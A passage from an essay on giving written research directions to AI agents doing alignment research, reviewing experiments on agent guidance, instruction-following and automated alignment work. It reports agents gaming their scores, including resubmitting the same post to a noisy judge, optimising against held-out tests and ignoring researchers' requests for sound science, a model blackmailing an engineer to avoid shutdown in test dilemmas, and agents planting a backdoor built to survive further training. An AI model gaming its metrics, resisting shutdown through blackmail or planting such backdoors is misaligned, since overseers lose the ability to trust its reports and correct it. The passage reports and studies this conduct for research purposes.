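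An agent can misapply even a rule it can check if it doesn't know the reason for it. Perez advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and start another by evening. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which doesn't sleep. His advice to test on at least 300 examples, and preferably 1,000, applies better to agents because the margin of error is the same whoever runs the test. For a model that is right about half the time, it is roughly 6 percentage points with 300 examples and 3 with 1,000.

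Pointers to experience are the least useful to an agent working alone. Perez writes that the main thing in learning from a mentor is a strong mental model of what the mentor would say, which an agent lacks. But the pointers do suggest recording the questions juniors brought to mentors and the answers they got. Perez also asks juniors to bring a list of possible next steps to meetings, because supervisors find it easier to rank such a list than to write one. Those rankings would be a ready source of preference labels.

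UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a fund that has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, also offered more than a written agenda. It could provide researchers with an expert to discuss ideas with throughout a project.

### Rewriting a passage as an instruction

Nanda tells researchers to be "ruthless about dropping less promising directions where necessary", but to beware of switching costs. A junior researcher can make sense of this with a mentor's help. An agent would need something closer to the following invented instruction:

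> Once a day, name the assumption this direction most depends on and the cheapest experiment that could show it is false. If you haven't run that experiment, run it next. Keep a list of two other projects you could start, with a pilot result for each. Recommend stopping if the experiment goes against the assumption twice and you have checked for bugs, or if five days pass without a result that would persuade a sceptic and another project has a more promising pilot. Recommend at most one switch a week. Send your recommendation to your supervisor with the evidence for and against it. Keep all records of the stopped project.

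The daily check and the small experiment come from elsewhere in Nanda's post, and the list of alternatives comes from Perez. The two failures, the five days and the weekly limit are made up. Nanda had a good reason to leave such numbers out. He warns that some researchers stay too long in a hopeless direction while others never commit to anything, so they need opposite advice. He trusts readers to know which kind they are. An agent's operators would have to watch it work to learn which mistake it makes, then set the numbers to correct for that mistake.

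The longer version still relies on the agent's judgment about what would persuade a sceptic and which pilot is more promising. These questions are narrower than whether a direction is promising, and a supervisor could check the answers more easily. The operators could also test the instruction on old projects by checking whether an agent following it recommends stopping where a senior researcher did, much as MYCIN's builders reran old cases after adding a rule.

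### What the texts leave out

The operators would need records of past decisions for that test, and researchers have published few. Perez says the most useful comment on an early plan is often that the project wouldn't matter even if it succeeded, but he doesn't describe a plan he dropped for this reason. Anthropic and UK AISI list the projects they want, but not those they turned down. Surveys don't provide these records either. Arb Research admits in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people could already write a paper about. Raemon and colleagues list many guides under research taste, but only one research journal, by Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

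Christiano's essay is the main exception. It contains three of his own proposals, the reason each one ran into trouble, and a failure story he had to repair. An agent could learn more about what he considers plausible from these than from his general description of the method. Nanda also links to recordings of himself doing research and a write-up of how one project went, which may be better material for an agent than his advice.

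Researchers also seldom say where they were wrong. Perez does, about how much to read before starting a project. He used to spend a month on earlier papers, then decided that most of them were irrelevant and nearly stopped reading them. He now thinks it depends on the topic, and that work on resisting adversarial attacks, for example, has a large and useful literature. Readers can learn from these two mistakes when the advice to read less applies, which they couldn't learn from the advice alone.

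Nanda's advice shows how such a text can go out of date. His 2025 post on taste listed sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret, among the common techniques a researcher should understand. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with him, wrote that they were the field's biggest bet and hadn't lived up to initial expectations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda then explained why his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could test whether its methods helped. An agent given only the post on taste would see sparse autoencoders recommended as standard knowledge and wouldn't learn that Nanda had since changed his approach. He had also promised a post on choosing a research problem and shared a draft, but about ten months after the index of his series was published,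 it listed a guide to writing papers but not the promised post.

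## Research directions given to teams of AI agents

Researchers wrote most of these essays and agendas for people. In 2026, two teams at Anthropic gave research directions to AI agents and compared their results with those of agents that chose their own directions. The assigned directions seemed to help in an April experiment on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They made no measurable difference in an August experiment that used ideas from 28 alignment researchers.

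### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. If the stronger model just copies those labels, it will learn the weaker model's mistakes too. The aim is to train it to be more accurate than the weaker model without giving it any labels known to be correct.

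In the April experiment, from Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The student was about eight times the size of the teacher. The score is the share of the gap closed, called "performance gap recovered" (PGR). With the earlier example's floor of 60% and ceiling of 80%, the people's PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and the agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

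Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for five days and cost about $22 per agent per hour. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They could invent new methods, while the people were tuning existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same test questions.

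The agents' best method also worked on other data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another good method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of finding out which answers Sonnet 4 preferred was too crude, and they tried only one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but by Wen and colleagues' account it had scored 0.78, well below the best.

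### Nine starting points

Each of the nine agents started from a different suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, and another was to reweight the training data. *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) quotes a third, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", which means getting a model to use what it already knows without giving it labels.

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. These agents soon settled on similar ideas and progressed more slowly. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score, which would put their score a little under 0.7.

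Wen and colleagues call this narrowing "entropy collapse". To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training (training a model on its own predictions). They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working in each family. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If six use self-training and three use data filtering, it is about 0.9 bits. If all nine use self-training, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly among the agents without suggestions, while the others stayed spread across families.

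*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training. A single agent can also narrow its search. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), an agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score tends to settle into refining its current best version unless somebody directs it from outside.

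The suggestions contained very little of the researchers' judgment. An agent could learn where to start looking, but not why that place was promising or what to avoid there. Wen and colleagues didn't try nine suggestions drawn at random from a list of known methods. If random ones had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from sending the agents to different places, not from the researchers' choice of places. The experiment had only one team with suggestions and one without, so some of the difference may be luck.

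### Directions the researchers expected to fail

Wen and colleagues report that many directions they had expected to fail worked when the agents tried them. They don't say how many there were or how often their pessimism was justified, so readers can't tell how accurate their predictions were overall. But if they had given the agents a list of expected dead ends, which a direction document might include, the agents could have missed some good methods.

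Their paper suggests two ways such a list could mislead. First, a method may fail because of a fixable fault, such as a badly chosen training setting. An agent that reads the training logs can correct the setting and try again, while one that looks only at the score may abandon the whole direction. A researcher who remembers only that something "didn't work" could make the same mistake. Second, results can depend on the size of the model. Directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed in this experiment, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models.

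Cost may be a third reason, though this is conjecture. If a direction needs 50 failed attempts before one works, a researcher with two months to spare could reasonably conclude that it doesn't work, but an agent costing $22 an hour might get through all 50.

A dead end is therefore more useful to an agent if the record includes the conditions under which it failed. An invented entry might read:

> We tried rewarding the student for consistent answers 12 times on a 4-billion-parameter model, and no attempt scored above 0.2. The student learned to give the same answer to everything. The approach is worth trying again if you can penalise that, or with a larger model.

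Agents log their failures by default. Wen and colleagues propose using these logs to train later agents and to keep people from repeating the failures.

### Detailed ideas and fixed workflows

In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that more detailed guidance tended to make the agents less effective. This finding is preliminary, and they didn't confirm it at full scale.

In some of these runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed that. Others sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power they could have redirected after the first bad results. Because Claude wrote the ideas and they lacked variety, this is only weak evidence against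 giving agents specific ideas from experienced people.

Agents also did worse when they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train in full and analyse the results in a fixed order. This workflow made them rush into full training even when an idea depended on a doubtful assumption. Without it, they first tested the assumption with a small experiment, as Nanda advises people to do. So turning his advice into a compulsory routine might produce less of the behaviour he recommends.

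### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested specific ideas from people. Its agents trained small open models further to try to correct ten known faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks.

Before each run, four agents surveyed the published methods. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed their own methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their scores. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

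For each fault, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance, and its overall score was the geometric mean of those scores. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 33% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

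The researchers' ideas came through the data company Surge AI. All 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, and described the training objective, where the data would come from and how to generate it. They could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert then reviewed each proposal. The 30 accepted ideas covered seven of the ten faults, with seven ideas for jailbreaks and one for power seeking.

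Chen and colleagues first implemented the ideas as written. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. But the researchers who proposed the ideas never saw a score and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

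The summary in Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is less precise than the corresponding chart in the paper. It reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The chart compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, and the best human idea on deception closed at least half the gap.

In the more relevant test, Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to something else only if that was clearly better after they had given the idea a fair try. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

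Giving the agents a variety of ideas didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents all had the same one, and seven whose agents each had a different one. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. As they acknowledge later in the paper, it doesn't test whether human ideas help, because the agents in both sets of runs had read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. It also captured little of the researchers' judgment, because each researcher supplied a method but not the alternatives they had rejected or the results that would have made them abandon it. The researchers had an average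 of 2.5 years in the field, and many of them weren't very senior.

### Judgment built into the score

The agents relied on people's judgment about what to measure, even though they may not have needed a person's idea. Chen and colleagues showed this by having one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

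In another run, agents worked on ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version scored 48 out of 100, but the evaluation automatically rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had included this check because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. The best version that passed scored 22.

That check is recorded judgment. The agents might ignore a sentence in a prompt, but they couldn't succeed by ignoring the check. It works only for problems that somebody has foreseen and can measure. In both experiments, some agents tried to game their scores in ways the researchers then had to detect and exclude.

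Good measurements may also have helped with a more realistic model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. This is more encouraging than the earlier result with Sonnet 4, though it covers only those ten faults.

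### Why the results differed

The two experiments differed in several ways besides the directions themselves, and neither team isolated the cause.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model running the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Open, with most known methods scoring about 0.2 | Well-studied faults with published remedies |
| Direction | A vague suggestion, different for each agent | A detailed method, usually shared by the team |
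| Prepared survey of the literature | No | Yes |
| Comparison | One team with directions, one without | 30 runs with a human idea, 30 without |
| Effect of directions | Faster progress and a higher final score | No measurable gain |

One possible explanation is that directions help only while they keep agents working on different ideas. In the jailbreak test, teams with five different ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams ended near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. The agents could see which methods were scoring well and were free to switch to them.

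One way to test this would be to hold agents to their directions for longer. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that holds agents to their directions for at least 60 "ticks" of the system's clock but isn't allowed to choose or steer those directions. More variety might not have helped, though, since Chen and colleagues found no link across the ten faults between how widely agents explored and how well they did.

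The literature survey may have taken the place of directions. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from a sycophancy run but kept a survey, the agents closed 29% of the gap, compared with 21% when they had neither. The difference fits this explanation, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than this difference. The newer model may also have been better at choosing where to start, but neither team tested this.

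The best-supported explanation is that the human ideas added little that the agents wouldn't have found themselves. On deception, the best human idea was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' best method had the same core idea. On sycophancy and power seeking, AI judges rated the human ideas as slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods. The agents also relied heavily on published work, with 98% of their sycophancy methods following the approach of one 2023 paper. A good suggestion might help more on a problem with no such paper. Running the newer agents on the weak-to-strong problem, with and without a survey and with and without suggestions, would distinguish between some of these explanations.

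### Diversity in place of taste

Critics of automated research often argue that models lack taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". An idea that sounds elegant can do worse than a simple one. Anthropic adds that agents running many cheap experiments might "brute force" what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

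Agents whose ideas are worse than a good researcher's could still be more likely to find one that works, if they try enough different ideas. To use invented numbers, suppose one in five of the researcher's ideas succeeds, and she has time to try five. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If only one in 50 of the agents' ideas succeeds but they try 150, their chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%. Both figures assume that the ideas succeed or fail independently. If the agents' 150 ideas are variations on just five, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, their chance falls to about 10%.

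Diversity matters in principle, and the April experiment is some evidence that it matters in practice. The August experiment is evidence against a practical benefit, since starting with more varied ideas didn't improve the results. Chen and colleagues also tried forcing variety by rejecting any method that an AI judge found too predictable. On sycophancy, this raised the benchmark score but worsened the score in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed about the same and the audit score improved a lot. Together, the two experiments make a better case for trying many ideas than for making them diverse.

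Trying many remedies is practical only if each experiment takes little time and compute. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only after a model has worked for days, so testing one remedy could take many long runs. They suggest training a model to predict which remedies will work before anybody tries them, which would be a form of taste, at least for narrow questions.

It also depends on having a score. Both teams chose problems that a program could grade, and both warn that most alignment research isn't like that. Even where a metric exists, agents may misread what the task is for, as *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports. Fuzzy tasks depend on reviewers, and people who judge research proposals often disagree. Suppose a reviewer recognises every idea that works but also approves 5% of those that don't. She would approve, on average, one idea that works and 0.2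 that don't from the researcher's five. She would approve three that work and about seven that don't from the agents' 150, with no score to help her distinguish them.

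## Whether agents follow written guidance

An agent could abandon a direction document as easily as Chen and colleagues' agents could drop the researchers' ideas, or never absorb it in the first place. Take the invented advice to avoid projects that train and test lie detectors only on instructed lies. An agent could fail to act on it in four ways:

| Failure | What the agent does | Likely remedy |
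|---|---|---|
| It never reads the guidance | Plans the experiment without opening the file | Put the advice in the prompt |
| It loses the guidance among other instructions | Reads the advice along with 80 other lines, then uses instructed lies anyway | Shorten the list, or repeat the advice at the planning stage |
| It follows the wording and misses the purpose | Adds ten uninstructed lies to a test set of 2,000 | Explain the purpose |
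| It follows the guidance until a score pulls the other way | Starts with uninstructed lies, then switches because instructed ones score higher | Change the score |

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from coding tasks, office tasks and short writing exercises, not from alignment research. The main exception is a set of runs by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation.

### Guidance files for coding agents

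Software developers already write something like a direction document for coding agents. A file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md sits in a project's main folder and describes its layout, tools and conventions. Agent software usually loads the file into the prompt, so the agent is unlikely to miss it. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether guidance files help coding agents. They gave four agents 300 problems from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a guidance file. The agents tried each problem without a guidance file and with a model-generated one. On the lesser-known projects, they also tried each problem with the developers' file. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

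| Guidance file | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files.

The agents followed the guidance files. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of that difference arises because projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, but agents also used such tools more with a file than without one on the same problems. They ran more tests and read more files too, which explains the higher cost. Following the guidance did not make them more successful. Many of the guidance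 files included an overview of the code, for example, but agents could work out the layout without one, and those given an overview took at least as many steps to find the relevant files.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models on 17 problems from three projects. The agents had no guidance, the whole context file in their prompt, or topic pages they could open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53% of attempts with no guidance, 56% with the whole file and 56% with topic pages. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 59%, 57% and 53%, respectively. The experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time.

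Khatri then looked at the attempts that had nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information about the project. In one problem, the agent needed to write code that renews a login token before it expires, but it wrote code that retries after a failure. Choosing between those designs takes judgment, and the guidance files mostly recorded conventions, so the result is weak evidence about files that try to record judgment.

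One line in a project's file, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how an agent worked. Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with the file, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. This comes from only a few problems, and Khatri noticed it after the fact. Still, lines in a direction document should probably be like this warning, which was specific and told the agent something it couldn't easily have guessed.

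### Packaged instructions

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with example files or working code. The agent gets a short description of each skill and opens the ones that seem necessary.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including office work, software and natural science, and paired each with human-supplied skills. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, with and without the skills, and a program checked the results. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 29 points, compared with 12 in software engineering, where models already know the usual procedures.

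These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical skill, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Many skills also contained code that the agent could run, or details of the file format that the checking program expected. Still, the contrast with AGENTS.md files makes sense, because a skill often held a procedure that the agent didn't know, while a guidance file often described a project that the agent could inspect.

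On three combinations, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 12 points compared with having no skills, while human-supplied skills raised it by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated with confidence. Model-written guidance also did worse than human-written guidance in Gloaguen's experiment. An operator who asks an agent to draft its own direction document should therefore expect to correct it.

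Compact and standard-length skills were associated with gains of 19 and 22 points, and the most comprehensive skills with a gain of less than one point. Gains were 10 points on tasks with four or more skills and 18 or 19 points on tasks with fewer. These comparisons are between different tasks, and the ones that needed long instructions may have been harder. The results still give reason to doubt that a senior researcher should write down everything she knows and give it all to an agent at once.

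Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simple one would do. In others, it displaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used. The agents had applied the instructions where they didn't fit, which also happened with Wen and colleagues' fixed workflow. Li and colleagues trace these failures to skills that gave one correct procedure with no guidance on when not to use it. They suggest that skill writers state a procedure's limits and supply a simpler fallback. The invented advice about instructed lies has the same defect because it leaves out the exception for quick first checks.

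Agents usually opened the relevant skills, so retrieval wasn't the main problem. But each task came with the right skills, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever its operators have installed, and people have published about two million skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a test of this on research tasks in materials science and biology, with agents that choose from an installed library, but doesn't yet report results. A short direction document fits in the prompt, so an agent doesn't have to find it. An archive of several hundred worked critiques might not fit, and an agent would have to recognise which critique applied to its proposal.

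### Too many instructions

Once guidance is in the prompt, it competes with everything else there. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word, avoiding another, or ending with a particular sentence. A program checked every rule. The share of essays that obeyed all of them fell quickly:

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
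|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Writing the rules as a list, a table or ordinary prose didn't prevent the collapse.

When rules are harder, models start failing with fewer of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time, including exact paragraph counts and bans on a particular letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all its rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or try five times raised the number of rules they could handle by only one or two.

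Vasileva found that a model's failures on different rules were almost independent. If a model obeys each of *k* rules with probability *p*, its chance of obeying all of them is therefore roughly *p*ᵏ. At 95% reliability per rule, the chance of obeying every rule is 36% for 20 rules and under 2% for 80. Raising reliability to 99% per rule increases the chance for 80 rules to 45%.

These tests are harder on an agent than a direction document would be. Most lines in such a document wouldn't apply to a given proposal, and an agent that forgot one of 80 lines would still have followed the other 79. An agent that can run code could also check its word counts, but it couldn't use code to check whether a project has a hidden shortcut.

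Research agents also have to keep following guidance over hours of work. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier measurements. In one, compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation, and by more than 40% when new instructions kept arriving. In another test, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22 points. An operator could easily do something similar by showing the agent the relevant lines again whenever it has to choose its next experiment.

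In a more realistic test, *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the prompt, project files, skills and tool descriptions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, obeyed 86% of the rules that applied. But agents would have followed some of these rules without being told. To identify them, Huang and colleagues ran jobs without a given rule and observed what nine models did by default, and they labelled other rules by hand. On rules that opposed the default, every model scored 4 to 7 points lower than it did overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed 79% of them.

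The lower figure is the relevant one because a researcher's document is useful only where her judgment differs from the agent's. The percentages are rough, since an AI judge scored most of the rules and agreed with human reviewers only 69% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested older models on four pairs of conflicting instructions. The models tended to follow instructions in the system prompt, a project file or the user's request, and tended not to follow those in skill descriptions. With so few pairs, the result is only a tentative reason to keep a direction document out of the skills folder.

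### Arcadia Impact's automated runs

In each of Arcadia Impact's 2026 alignment research runs, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how a program or a model would score their work. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and every submission got a score on a public leaderboard. The agents could read each other's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

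To learn what an agent was trying to do, Arcadia's researchers copied its conversation partway through and questioned the copy. A separate model compared the agent's stated goal and behaviour with what the researchers had wanted. It rated the agent from 0, for aiming only to do well on the measurement, to 100, for aiming only to achieve the intended outcome. An agent could lie when questioned, but several openly described how they were gaming the measurement.

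In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. The score was accuracy on held-out data, as long as the model stayed coherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Through the check-ins, Arcadia found three agents that had strayed. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. This did little visible damage to the run, so the researcher could easily have missed it.

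The second task was to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that further training on random data wouldn't remove. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive. Arcadia considers this by far its most successful run, and a rerun with one fewer agent went similarly. Arcadia's explanation is that agents who could no longer raise the score were free to pursue what the score was meant to measure. If that is right, an operator might do more to get agents to follow a direction document by removing the leaderboard than by rewriting the document.

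The third task was the fuzziest. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post, scored by an AI judge, arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who used it. Arcadia hoped that successive agents would add evidence and improve the argument, but after about 150 submissions little had changed except the wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out how the judge scored and noticed that it gave the same text different scores. They then kept resubmitting the same post to get a higher score.

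When Arcadia's researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents mostly kept maximising the score, as their original prompt had told them to. They were still following written guidance, but not the guidance the researchers had come to care about. A direction document would conflict with the main instruction in the same way in any run where that instruction is to raise a number.

Arcadia then ran the third task again with a different Claude model, more time, a different number of agents and no interventions. The agents went back to resubmitting. The most likely causes are the noisy judge, the leaderboard and the instruction to maximise the score, since these stayed the same while so much else changed. Arcadia also suspects that the agents took the request for a one-sided argument as a sign that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable.

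The score's influence was especially clear in one agent in the rerun. After a restart cleared its context, the agent stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, which was real research. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and immediately went back to trying to raise its score. It could evidently do what the researchers wanted, so explaining the task more clearly might not have helped.

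A reader of Arcadia's account had asked Claude Fable to develop a program that redraws images as polygons, and had told it in writing that the true goal was to do well on hidden images, not to overfit the visible score. Its last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds, though the reader had also demanded 20 submissions, which may have encouraged padding. Models can set written criteria aside even without a leaderboard, as some did when judging research proposals with a rubric.

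### Training on documents that give reasons

All of this guidance reached the agents as text to read while they worked. Developers can also train a model on a document, so that its contents shape the model's behaviour without taking up space in the prompt. Anthropic has done this with Claude's constitution, a long statement of how the company wants Claude to think and behave.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy took the unethical option in three such dilemmas.

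| Extra training material | Rate of unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Refusals that also explained the ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite to match the constitution | 19% |

The model refused in every example in the first two sets. To get the explanations, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction about values to the prompt while generating the answers and removed it before training. The explained refusals may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the explanations.

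The advice data is stronger evidence of generalisation, because in those examples the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The model still behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. It also did better than models trained on refusals on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The advice data needed only 3 million tokens, while refusals needed about 85 million to achieve a similar result. Most of the benefit came from the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its context.

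In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model writes many documents resembling ordinary web text and developers train another model on them. Some of the documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. Models trained this way also kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

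A companion paper, *Model Spec Midtraining*, makes this a separate stage. After a model's initial training on general text, developers train it on documents about its specification (a statement of how it should behave) and then on examples of the behaviour. On the open model Qwen3-32B, the full procedure reduced misbehaviour in similar dilemmas from 54% to 7%. Using examples to teach the model to reason about its specification, without the document stage, reduced it to 14%.

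The paper also reports that when models read documents about different specifications and were then trained on identical examples, each generalised in the direction its own specification implied. Together, these experiments are good evidence that examples with reasons generalise better than examples alone, at least for ethical behaviour. They don't show that reasons can replace examples, and Kutasov and colleagues think the two work best together.

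### Explaining the verdicts in a direction document

Neither experiment trained a model on anyone's research taste, so extending these results to research judgment is an inference. Still, the results suggest a way around the ambiguity of preference labels. A document explaining that the invented researcher cares about tests a probe can't pass by using a shortcut might show a model why she preferred proposal B to proposal A, without many extra comparisons.

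There are reasons to expect a smaller benefit than Anthropic found. Models' training data already includes much more about blackmail and honesty than about why alignment projects fail. Even 3 million tokens is far more than a researcher would write. Anthropic had models produce its training text from the constitution, but a model expanding ten pages of research advice would have to fill many gaps with its own judgment. If the researcher came up with her reasons only after reaching her verdict, training could teach the model to apply a mistaken reason in cases where her instinct would have been right.

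The experiments also don't show that adding reasons to a prompt works as well as training on them. Reasons make a prompt longer, and the longest skills helped least. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to game its rewards if training encouraged it. Arcadia's agents might have resubmitted the same blog post even if a document had explained the purpose of the research well.

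A small experiment could test whether the reasons help. Operators would give some agents a direction document containing only verdicts, and others the same document with a reason for each verdict. Both groups would then judge proposals on which the wording and the reason disagree. One proposal might be an hour-long pilot to check that the code runs, using only instructed lies. Another might use only uninstructed lies but put them in much longer transcripts than the honest answers, so that a probe could succeed by detecting length. An agent that had learned only the rule would reject the pilot and approve the second study, which is the opposite of what the researcher would decide.

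## Critiques of arguments rated by experts

A direction document that gives reasons is only as useful as those reasons, and in much of alignment research no experiment can check them. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected objections to arguments and had experts rate how good each objection was. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is the main attempt so far to record expert judgment through worked critiques.

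### Judging objections instead of conclusions

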